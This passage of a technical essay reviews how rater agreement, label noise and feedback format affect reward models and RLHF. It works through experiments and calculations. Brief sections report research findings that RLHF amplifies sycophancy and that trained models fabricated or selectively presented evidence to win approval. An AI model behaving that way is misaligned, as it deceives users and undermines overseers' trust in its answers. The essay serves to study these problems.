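| Label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.75 |
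| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| Loss with a flip rate | 0.04 | 0.12 |

With ordinary DPO, a surprising label pushes the rewards 19 times as hard as an expected one. Smoothing weakens that push. Its negative number means that an expected label pulls the rewards back together, which stops the model from becoming too confident. Robust DPO makes every push larger, so its training is more sensitive to which labels are wrong. With the flip-rate loss, surprising labels have little effect on training.

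Xu's own method, FA-DPO, uses this last loss but estimates a separate error rate for each pair from features such as length. If the estimate for a pair is above 50%, the loss pushes the policy in the opposite direction, just as flipping the label would. A developer could instead estimate an error rate for each rater.

The researchers tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B with rule-based flips in UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs, followed by the win rate against the original model:

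| Method | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 73.9 / 62.9 | 65.0 / 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 75.2 / 64.5 | 65.7 / 56.1 |
| Robust DPO | 74.0 / 59.8 | 64.0 / 55.9 |
| FA-DPO | 78.8 / 65.1 | 78.9 / 68.5 |

FA-DPO was just as accurate with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, while the methods that assume a single error rate hardly improved on ordinary DPO. But the test favored FA-DPO, because FA-DPO used response length to look for mistakes and the researchers had used length, among other features, to decide which pairs to flip. Real raters may make mistakes for reasons no one has thought to measure.

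The results without added flips are a better guide to ordinary data. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO raised the small model's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO. In that test, the correction made the model better at ranking existing responses but did not improve the responses it generated.

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the worst-fitting labels, in a share equal to the estimated error rate. A developer who believed the 39% figure would therefore discard almost two-fifths of HH-RLHF, probably including many correct labels.

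Although the paper is about mistakes that depend on the response, its experiments flip labels at fixed rates. The researchers converted ratings from three datasets into good and bad labels, flipped 20% of them, and trained small reward models. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that a reward model explains. "F-correction" is an older method that adjusts the loss using estimated flip rates:

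| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 20% flipped | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| F-correction, 20% flipped | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| SelectiveRM, 20% flipped | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |
| SelectiveRM, 5% flipped | 0.376 | 0.474 | 0.791 |

Switching to SelectiveRM helped much more than reducing the flips from 20% to 5% did after the switch. The researchers don't report results for uncorrected training with 5% flips, so the table doesn't show how much a more reliable format would have helped on its own. SelectiveRM also relied on an existing reward model that had already learned a good deal about which responses people prefer, using that model's internal representations to measure similarity.

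The team then trained policies using reward models based on PKU-SafeRLHF. SelectiveRM gave a higher safety score than uncorrected training in all six comparisons (two language models on three tests), but most of the gains were small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses to 2,000 harmful prompts rose from 72.7% to 74.5%. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

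### Whether a correction can replace a better format

If the mistakes are purely random, a correction can stop a reward model from memorising them, but it can't recover the lost information. The worst-case minimum number of labels applies to every training method, including those designed for noisy data. Robust DPO, for example, removes the average effect of the mistakes but makes training more variable, so the developer needs more labels to average out the variation.

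When random error is the only problem, correcting for it therefore doesn't change the break-even price much. A developer who already uses a correction should still be willing to pay up to about 23% more per label to go from 72% to 77% agreement. The agreement figures also supply the error rate that label smoothing or robust DPO requires, which is 17% for the kappa of 0.44.

Corrections help more when mistakes follow a pattern the developer can identify. For instance, if raters often misjudge long responses, a loss that assumes a higher error rate on pairs that contain them could be cheaper than a new format. To find such a pattern, the developer would need a sample of careful expert labels.

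## Checking whether raters agree for the wrong reason

High agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) cite a manual for labelling dialogue that describes kappa, a measure of agreement, as a way to "assess labelling accuracy".

Suppose each rater mislabels 15% of pairs under either of two formats. In format A the raters err independently, so two of them agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs, and kappa is 0.49. In format B they all err on the same 15%, perhaps because the worse response in those pairs is longer. They agree on every pair, and kappa is 1. By the break-even calculation in the last section, a label in format B would seem to be worth about two in format A. But extra labels only help in format A:

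| Raters per pair | Wrong majority labels, format A | Wrong majority labels, format B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 11 | 0.3% | 15% |

Spreading the labels over new pairs doesn't help format B either, because raters would make the same kind of mistake on those.

Real formats produce a mixture of random and shared errors, and a change of format can exchange one for the other:

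| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that all raters get wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Random errors on the other pairs | 15% | 5% |
| Correct labels from a single rater | 81% | 81% |
| Agreement between two raters | 76% | 92% |
| Correct labels from a very large group | 95% | 85% |

Here the new format raises agreement by 16 points and leaves individual raters exactly as accurate as before. It is still the worse choice for a developer with plenty of labels, because averaging can't remove the errors that remain.

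### Why a reward model learns shared errors

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used a simulation to show that machine learning tolerates random disagreement but not patterned disagreement. They created 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five correct labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones. They repeated this at 200 levels of error, covering kappas from 0 to 1.

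When the errors were random, the network did not learn them, even at very low kappas. It scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were the annotator's.

The result changed when the simulated annotator overused the rarest label. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same bias, the usual test could overstate the network's performance. This happened only at kappas below about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly, but with a weak predictor it could happen even above 0.8, which many researchers in the field took as a guarantee of good data.

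Testing a reward model on held-out pairs labeled by the same raters has the same problem. In format B, a reward model that copied the raters perfectly would score 100% on those pairs despite misranking 15% of them, while one that ranked every pair correctly would score 85%.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two annotators' labels are related on the items where they disagree. If they are, the disagreement has a pattern that a model could learn. The test can't work for a forced choice, because two raters who disagree have always picked opposite responses. A developer could instead check whether one rater usually picks the longer response when the two disagree. Neither test would find the error in format B, because it has no disagreements.

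### Irrelevant cues and AI judges

Some formats may encourage shared errors more than others. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open-weight AI judges, two small and two large. They recorded which response each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing response in a more confident, complex or flattering style, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses directly, and in about 9% when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7. The three styles had almost the same effect.

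The judge's first preference may have been wrong, so a flip isn't necessarily a mistake. Some flips might also have happened with any rewording, which testing a neutral rewrite would have shown.

A second experiment avoids the first problem by using 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check. When both responses followed all the rules but one had an added distractor, the judges scored them equally in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although their instructions were to consider only the rules. The two large judges also compared a response that followed every rule with one that broke some. Making the faulty response more assertive made these judges much less accurate in comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two rules, but hardly affected their scores.

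Scores may have an advantage partly because they are too coarse to register a small cue. *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a 2026 study of AI judges of speech, tested the effect of adding a second of silence to each end of a clip. One judge's scores barely moved, but in comparisons its preference for the padded clip fell to about 7%. Coarseness can hide real differences too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs by score and by direct comparison, and the comparisons revealed differences in quality that tied scores had hidden.

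Tripathi's study used open models from 2024 as judges and included no human raters. People may notice that a confident tone is unfounded when a model would not, or they may be tired and be fooled by it more often. The 35% and 9% figures therefore can't be used to predict the results of a human labelling project, though a developer could run the same experiment with people.

### What human raters reward

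The closest evidence from human raters comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers evaluated them, either by scoring each response against a detailed list of criteria or by choosing between two. The lawyers favoured the response of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when choosing and 54.2% of the time when scoring, and choosing took less than half as long.

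But the better response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. To separate the two, the researchers regenerated the weaker response so that it was longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps a response as much as shortness hurts it, the two rates give an estimate of its effect:

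effect of length = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

win rate without it = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 = 57.0%

By this estimate, about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for excellent responses was associated with length. The 57.0% is not far above the 54.2% for scores, so choices might lose most of their advantage if the responses were equally long. This comparison is rough because the lawyers didn't score the regenerated responses. Yang and colleagues also point out that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of the length effect is not a bias.

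A confident tone can have a similar influence. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged puzzle moves from the messages that accompanied them. They accepted 79.0% of correct moves when the messages were plain, but only 60.1% when the researchers added hedges based on a model's own, rather unreliable, measure of uncertainty. When the hedges matched the actual mistakes, people distinguished right from wrong moves better than with plain messages. Raters who respond to tone are therefore not always making an error, but they depend on the tone reflecting how likely the answer is to be right.

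References can make a response look trustworthy whether or not they support it. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes by users of AI systems with web search. Users favoured longer responses and those with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning the vote (a coefficient of 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). These are correlations, so something else about heavily cited responses may have attracted the votes.

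*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 102 researchers' votes on 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. These raters preferred answers with fewer citations and showed no significant preference for length. A bias found among general users therefore may not appear among specialists, though the lawyers' results suggest that expertise alone doesn't prevent such biases.

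The answer format can also change which kinds of mistakes people make. The annotators in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reviewed AI-generated labels, and some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a label as wrong. This requirement raised overall accuracy from 66% to 68%, but these annotators missed more of the errors, perhaps to avoid the extra work. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed this bias.

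### How a policy exploits a shared preference

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that when raters prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief, the bias enters the reward even with unlimited preference data, which leaves no random error.

For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer an agreeing response to one that corrects the user. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then ln(60/40), or 0.41, in favour of agreeing. Suppose also that the original policy agrees 20% of the time, and that responses differ in reward only through this bias. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/0.2), or about 7.6:

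odds: 0.20/0.80 × 7.6 = 1.9, or a 65% chance of agreeing

A preference held by three-fifths of raters has more than tripled the rate of agreement with false beliefs.

To see whether real reward models have this bias, the researchers took a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection chose agreeing responses more often on those questions and less often on the rest. The researchers used the reward models without changing them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from human raters.

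*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers more convincingly by fabricating evidence or presenting it selectively. Human approval rose, but correctness barely changed. Closer agreement among those raters would not have helped if the same evidence had persuaded them all.

### Four checks

*Items with known answers.* The developer collects pairs in which one response is verifiably right, such as a factual answer or a piece of code that passes its tests. In half of them the right response should be longer, and in the other half the wrong one. Several people label each pair under each format, and the developer checks the majority label, because single labels can't separate shared errors from random ones. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

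| Format | Correct when the right response is longer | Correct when the wrong response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 88% | 80% |
| Choices | 96% | 70% |

The two formats are almost equally accurate on average, but length affects accuracy much more under choices. Accuracy drops by 26 points under choices when the right response is shorter, compared with 8 points under the other format. If each accuracy figure came from 200 pairs, the difference between the two drops would be about 3.5 times its standard error. Choices would have looked better if the developer had tested only pairs in which the right response was longer.

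*Expert labels on a sample.* Many qualities have no answer key, so the developer needs careful expert judgments to compare with the raters' majority. The experts should have more time than the raters and access to sources, and they should check claims rather than give an overall impression. Otherwise they may respond to the same cues as the raters, which the lawyers seem to have done.

A developer can plant a distractor by changing one irrelevant feature of a response and checking whether the raters' preference changes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers a good design for testing the effect of a confident tone. It varied the tone of explanations by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely", assigned the tones at random regardless of whether an explanation contained an error, and checked that the edits didn't alter other features such as length. A developer could show these versions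 to raters under both feedback formats, along with a neutral rewrite to measure the effect of rewording alone.

A developer can check whether raters agree because of length by measuring agreement on pairs of responses that are nearly equal in length. Suppose a new format raises agreement from 70% to 80% on all pairs, but only from 66% to 67% on the equal-length pairs. Most of the gain then depends on a difference in length. Equal-length pairs may be harder to judge, so the developer should compare the 10-point and 1-point gains rather than the levels of agreement.

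If too few pairs have equal lengths, the developer can add length to the Bradley-Terry model, much as Hou and colleagues did:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(quality gap + b × length difference)

A larger b under the new format means that its raters favour length more. The formula assumes that the effect grows steadily with the difference in length, which may be wrong. In the lawyers' original comparisons, the intended better response won 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. Those rates showed no sign of the effect that appeared when the researchers reversed which response was longer.

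Once the developer has found a shared bias, telling raters to ignore the cue may not remove it. When Hou and colleagues told their AI judges to ignore length, at least 97% of the decisions stayed the same. *BA-DPO* (2026) instead corrects for the bias during training. It represents each rater's bias towards a chosen feature as a shared average plus that rater's deviation from it, and uses the average to remove the bias. The developer must name the feature in advance, and agreement statistics don't help find it, because only the deviations cause disagreement.

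### When a shared preference is worth serving

If all users like longer or warmer responses, there is a strong argument for providing them in matters of taste, where the only standard of quality is what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which aims to remove length bias, concedes that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons. Reducing the link between reward and length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which two methods of doing this lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

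The argument is weaker when the preference is based on a false belief. Users who reward an irrelevant citation presumably think it supports the claim. A developer can test this by telling some raters which citations are irrelevant and seeing whether they still prefer the response. If they don't, the original votes were mistakes by the raters' own standards.

It is also weaker when the preference depends on the format. Raters may attend to different qualities when they compare responses than when they score them, as Bansal's study suggested, and most users see only one response at a time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't express a preference at all, because people make up an answer on the spot from whatever cues are available. In their analysis, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict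 on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, which makes that verdict a poor guide to what users want.

Even when raters genuinely prefer longer responses, they may do so only up to a point. The human annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. A reward model trained mostly on moderate differences could learn that longer is always better, and a policy trained with it would then write more than the raters wanted.

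## Training only on pairs that raters agree about: what the experiments found

A developer can raise agreement without changing the feedback format by training only on the pairs that raters agree about. Several studies have tested whether this gives a better reward model. Their results apply to the choice of format only by analogy, because filtering removes disputed pairs, which are often the hard ones, while a new format keeps every pair and changes some of the labels.

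### Summaries with high, low and mixed agreement

Gooding and Mansoor, at Google, used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon's team had collected. They kept the pairs that more than one person had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen pairs.

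The accuracy results are shown as curves, without exact figures. The reward model trained on the spread set learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst, probably because many of its pairs had nearly even votes, which made the recorded winner close to random. The random test pairs had mixed agreement, which may have favoured training sets with a similar mixture.

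Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the results for the most accurate version of each reward model, with ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary, for comparison:

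| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L (no training) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The spread set did best on coherence and relevance, which Gooding and Mansoor stress because automatic measures capture them poorly. But it did much worse than the highest-agreement set on consistency (whether the summary is faithful to the facts in the source). Averaged over the four qualities, the correlations were 0.63 for the random set, 0.57 for both the spread and highest-agreement sets, and 0.13 for the lowest-agreement set.

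I wouldn't read much into the differences among the top three sets. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random and spread sets had similar levels of agreement, yet their correlations for consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. That gap of 0.34 probably comes from the particular pairs or the training run, and it is larger than the spread set's lead over the highest-agreement set on coherence (0.19) or relevance (0.23). Chance is a much less likely explanation for the lowest-agreement set's poor results.

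### What happened to the summarisation policy

Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train T5-small, a far smaller language model, to summarise Reddit posts, and graded its summaries with three versions of ROUGE. The spread set gave the highest scores before the policy began to overfit, and the lowest-agreement set gave the lowest. The highest-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three versions, although its reward model had ranked the test pairs well.

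They suggest that a reward model trained on obvious pairs may learn only superficial signs of quality. That is possible, but ROUGE is a poor test of it. ROUGE-L, shown in the table above, and the other two versions of ROUGE all matched the experts' ratings less closely than the highest-agreement reward model did on all four qualities. A policy could therefore have written better summaries without scoring higher on ROUGE. Those correlations come from news articles, so ROUGE may be a better guide for Reddit posts, but only human judgments of the policies' summaries could settle the matter.

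Gooding and Mansoor recommend aiming for good agreement while leaving room for informed disagreement. They also propose generating and labelling obvious pairs automatically, so that people can spend their time on the harder ones.

### Unanimous pairs against single labels

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report a more recent experiment at Meta, which runs AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators compared each pair of responses in a sample from user conversations and judged which was more engaging. The researchers then made three training sets. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The second contained every annotator's label for every pair, even when the labels conflicted. The third contained every pair with one of its three labels, drawn at random.

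They trained two kinds of reward model on each set, both based on Llama 3.1 70B. The pointwise kind scores each response separately, while the pairwise kind reads both responses together and predicts the winner. The table gives their accuracy on unanimous test pairs and on test pairs with one random label:

| Training set | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pointwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test |
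|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 59.0 | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| Unanimous pairs | 70.9 | 59.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| All labels | 70.6 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 61.5 |
| One random label per pair | 71.0 | 60.2 | 72.5 | 60.7 |

On the unanimous test, the choice of training set changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points for the pointwise models and 0.8 points for the pairwise ones. Training on any of the sets raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that labels from single annotators are good enough to train on.

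The "untrained" reward models scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had presumably been trained on earlier preference data, but not on these pairs. If so, the experiment measures what a new batch adds to an existing reward model, and a reward model trained from scratch might be more sensitive to the quality of its labels.

The training sets also differed in size. Nie and colleagues don't report how many pairs they used, but the unanimous set must have been smaller than the others, because it left out every disputed pair. The test results allow a rough estimate of how much smaller. Suppose the single-label test set is an ordinary sample of the same pairs, a share u of them unanimous, and the untrained pointwise model does no better than chance on the rest:

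59.0 = u × 66.8 + (1 − u) × 50

u = 9.0 / 16.8 = 0.54

The same calculation for the other reward models gives values between 0.43 and 0.54. So the unanimous set probably had about half as many pairs as the random-label set and about a sixth as many records as the set with all the labels.

Each unanimous pair was more useful on average, since about half as many of them trained an equally good reward model. But unanimous pairs also cost much more, because a developer must pay for three ratings of every pair and then discard about half the pairs, or roughly six ratings per pair kept. The random-label set would have needed only one rating per pair if the developer had planned it from the start.

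Keeping all the conflicting labels didn't help either, even though the training data then shows which pairs are disputed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models trained on every annotator's label still gave the two responses in a disputed pair about the same difference in reward as those in an agreed pair.

### Test sets with one label per pair

Training improved the three pointwise models by about 4 points on unanimous test pairs, but on single-label pairs two of them didn't improve and the other gained 1.2 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that developers need several ratings per test pair to measure improvement.

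The gain is smaller on the single-label test partly because that test includes disputed pairs. If half of the test pairs are disputed and the reward model does not improve on those, a 4-point gain on the unanimous half becomes a 2-point gain overall. The pairwise models gained between 1.5 and 2.4 points on the single-label test, which roughly fits this explanation. The pointwise models gained less, but without the number of test pairs we can't tell whether the shortfall is more than chance.

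This matters when comparing formats, because a test with one rating per pair could make a useful format look worthless. Developers can use a larger test set instead of unanimous labels. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many pairs. At one rating per pair, that means about four ratings for every six needed to get a unanimous pair. The larger set takes fewer ratings but more responses, so the better choice depends on which are harder to obtain.

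Unanimous test pairs can't show how a reward model handles disputed pairs, and any mistake that all three annotators share counts as the right answer. Meta filters the pairs it generates for annotation by differences in features such as length and number of emojis. This somewhat reduces the risk of shared mistakes, because annotators are less likely to agree based on those cues.

*ResponseRank* (2025) also trained on cheap labels and tested on more careful ones. It used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each of about 10,000 comparisons, and trained on one randomly picked annotation per comparison and tested on the majority label.

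### Where stricter agreement may help

Nie and colleagues limit their conclusion to engagement, which is a matter of taste, and warn that tasks needing factual precision may still require stricter agreement. They used a stricter filter themselves to teach the characters to send pictures unprompted, keeping only examples where annotators agreed that a picture suited the moment and that the instructions for drawing it suited the conversation.

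NVIDIA's filtering experiment offers some support for the warning. When Wang and colleagues put back the most disputed 10% of pairs, the one-point drop in the overall RewardBench result was uneven:

| RewardBench category | With the filter | With disputed pairs put back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Difficult chat | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 96.7 | 94.6 |

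The largest loss was in maths and code, where questions usually have one right answer, and ordinary chat hardly changed. This is consistent with disputed labels doing more harm on factual tasks, but a 2-point difference in one category could easily shrink if the experiment were repeated.

NVIDIA's filter was also much milder than Meta's, so it improved label quality while removing little data. NVIDIA applied the same rule to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, reasoning that wide disagreement means either the task was too subjective or some annotators had missed something important. In the second case, if one annotator noticed a factual error that the others missed, removing the pair also removes the only correct label.

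*HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores generated images, was trained with a much stricter filter. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main part of the dataset, and the developers trained only on pairs with more than 95% "confidence" between annotators. If confidence means the share who chose the same image, the rule requires unanimity, because even 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. If each annotator independently picked the better image 85% of the time, nine annotators would all be right on 23% of pairs and nineteen on 5%, so the developers would discard most of the data. The rule makes wrong labels rare, but it also favours pairs in which one image is plainly better.

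### Evidence from other policies

Nie and colleagues didn't train policies on their three sets. Reward-model accuracy can't replace that test, particularly because one of their chatbot versions scored unusually well on the reward model without engaging users more.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) does test how filtering affects a policy, using AI judges instead of people. It compares a filter based on the judges' majority with one that allows for judges making the same mistakes. Both filters kept the same number of pairs, which removes the difference in size that complicates Meta's experiment. The share of wrong labels differed by 4.4 percentage points between the two filtered sets, but the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter policies ranked test pairs equally well, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.3 points.

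The researchers also deliberately corrupted labels in a set of 800 pairs and trained a smaller policy on them with DPO. When at least 20% of the labels were wrong, the gap in reward between preferred and rejected responses clearly shrank, but the effect on accuracy was too small to detect. Both experiments measure how well a policy ranks existing responses, so they don't show whether the responses it generates got better or worse.

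For video generation, *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) reports a gain from adjusting the labels of disputed examples instead of dropping them. The reward model became more accurate as the researchers adjusted 150, then 300, then all of the disputed examples. Under two reinforcement-learning algorithms, policies trained with the adjusted reward model also scored higher than those trained with the original. With noisy labels, training on scores for single videos gave steadier accuracy than training on pairs, so the best format may depend on how noisy the labels are.

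Experiments like these are rare partly because few public datasets allow them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets seldom keep each annotator's label. PRISM, for example, has one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 was released with combined scores that don't identify the annotators. MultiPref is an exception, so researchers could use it to repeat Meta's comparison with training sets of equal size.

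### Reconciling the summary and chatbot results

Training on low-agreement pairs did serious harm in Google's experiment, but removing disputed pairs barely helped in Meta's. The two results are compatible because Google's lowest-agreement set contained only disputed pairs, while Meta's unfiltered sets also contained many pairs that annotators agreed on.

The earlier formula for random error shows how much this matters. Under that formula, a label is worth (1 − 2 × error rate)² as much as an error-free one.

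Suppose a developer has 2,000 pairs. On half of them, the easy ones, each rater is wrong 5% of the time, and on the other half, the hard ones, 40% of the time. Three raters would be unanimous on 57% of these pairs, close to the estimate for Meta's data. The table compares this mixture with sets made up entirely of hard or easy pairs:

| Training set | Pairs | Wrong labels | Worth in error-free labels |
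|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs only, one label each | 2,000 | 40% | 80 |
| Mixture, one label each | 2,000 | 22.5% | 605 |
| Mixture, unanimous pairs only | 1,138 | 5.6% | 895 |
| Easy pairs only, one label each | 2,000 | 5% | 1,620 |

The hard pairs alone are of very little use, which fits the poor results of Google's lowest-agreement set. Filtering the mixture makes the labels about as useful as a set 50% larger. If doubling a dataset adds about 1.1% to accuracy, as Stiennon's team estimated for summaries, a 50% increase adds only about 0.6%. In Meta's experiment, the unanimous set did 0.1 points worse than the random-label set with pointwise models and 0.4 points better with pairwise ones.

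The filter also needs 6,000 ratings. If the developer instead collected one rating for each of 6,000 different pairs, the labels would be worth about 1,815 error-free ones, twice as much as the filtered set. Filtering by agreement makes more sense when the developer already has several ratings per pair or can't get more pairs.

A better format could help more than a filter because the developer wouldn't have to discard any pairs. If it lowered the error rate to 5.6% on all 2,000 pairs, the labels would be worth about 1,575. The small effect of filtering in Meta's experiment is therefore not evidence that a format that really reduces random error would help just as little.

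The calculation is wrong to put the easy pairs far ahead of the mixture, since Google's highest-agreement set did no better overall than the spread and random sets. The formula accounts only for how often labels are wrong, so it treats a correct label on an obvious pair as just as informative as one on a close pair.

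## Why pairs with an obvious winner teach a reward model little

Google's high-agreement training set did no better than a random sample, although its labels were almost certainly more accurate. This is probably because a reward model soon learns to rank obvious pairs correctly, after which correct labels on such pairs barely change it. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the labeled winner. Experiments on which pairs are worth training on seem to conflict, partly because researchers define "easy" differently.

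### How hard one label pulls

Let g be the reward gap, r(chosen) − r(rejected), so that the loss is −ln σ(g). The slope of σ(g) is σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)), which gives:

slope of the loss = −σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)) / σ(g) = −(1 − σ(g))

The minus sign means that training widens the gap. Since σ(g) is the probability the model already gave to the rater's choice, the pull of a label is one minus that probability:

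| Reward gap | Probability given to the better response | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.993 |

About 75 correct labels at a reward gap of 5 change the reward model as much as one label at a gap of 0. One wrong label at a gap of 5 cancels about 148 correct labels at that gap.

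The gap in this formula is the difference between the rewards the model currently gives the two responses. At the start of training, the model gives both responses nearly the same reward, so an obvious pair affects training as much as any other. The pair stops being useful once the model has learned whatever makes it obvious.

The total change to the model also depends on how much its weights affect the gap. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) derive the same pull for DPO and conclude that pairs with a small gap are the most valuable, but they consider only the pull. Two almost identical responses always have a small gap, yet they teach the model very little because any change to its weights changes both rewards by almost the same amount.

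Qi and colleagues also argue from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a label is and is highest when raters split evenly. But if the two responses are identical, the label is completely unpredictable and still gives the reward model no useful information.

### How much one comparison reveals

Fisher information accounts for both factors, measuring how precisely a label can be used to estimate a weight in the model. For example, a reward model might have a single weight, w, the reward for each useful detail in an answer about boiling eggs. If answer B has d more details than answer A, the reward gap is w × d, and the probability that a rater picks B is p = σ(w × d).

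When the rater picks B, the label pulls w upwards with a strength of (1 − p) × d. When she picks A, it pulls w downwards with a strength of p × d. The Fisher information is the average of the squared pulls:

information = p × (1 − p)² × d² + (1 − p) × p² × d² = p(1 − p) × d²

Here p(1 − p) is the variance of the label, which is close to zero when nearly everyone picks the same response, and d² is the squared difference in the feature. Information adds up across independent comparisons, so with n of them the standard error of w is about 1/√(n × information).

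Which pairs are best depends on why the gap varies. Suppose B always has one more detail than A, but the answers also differ in tone, and the developer already knows how much tone is worth. Tone then changes the gap while the difference in details stays fixed. In this case, pairs give the most information about how much the extra detail is worth when p is 50%, where p(1 − p) peaks.

If the answers differ only in their details, a larger gap means a larger d. Replacing d with g/w gives:

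information = p(1 − p) × g² / w²

This is zero at a gap of 0, where the answers have the same number of details, and close to zero at very large gaps, where the label is a foregone conclusion. Setting the slope to zero gives g × tanh(g/2) = 2, which puts the peak at a gap of about 2.4. There, 92% of raters prefer the winner, and two raters agree 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of the time. The table compares the two cases, with the information as a share of its highest value:

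| Reward gap | Raters who prefer the winner | Agreement between two raters | Information, feature difference fixed | Information, gap grows with feature difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 79% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 85% | 31% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 18% | 93% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 3% | 38% |

If each detail is worth 0.8, a pair that differs by one detail has a gap of 0.8, as in the earlier egg example. Three details give a gap of 2.4, and six give 4.8. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of w would be 0.22 for pairs that differ by one detail, 0.12 for three and 0.19 for six.

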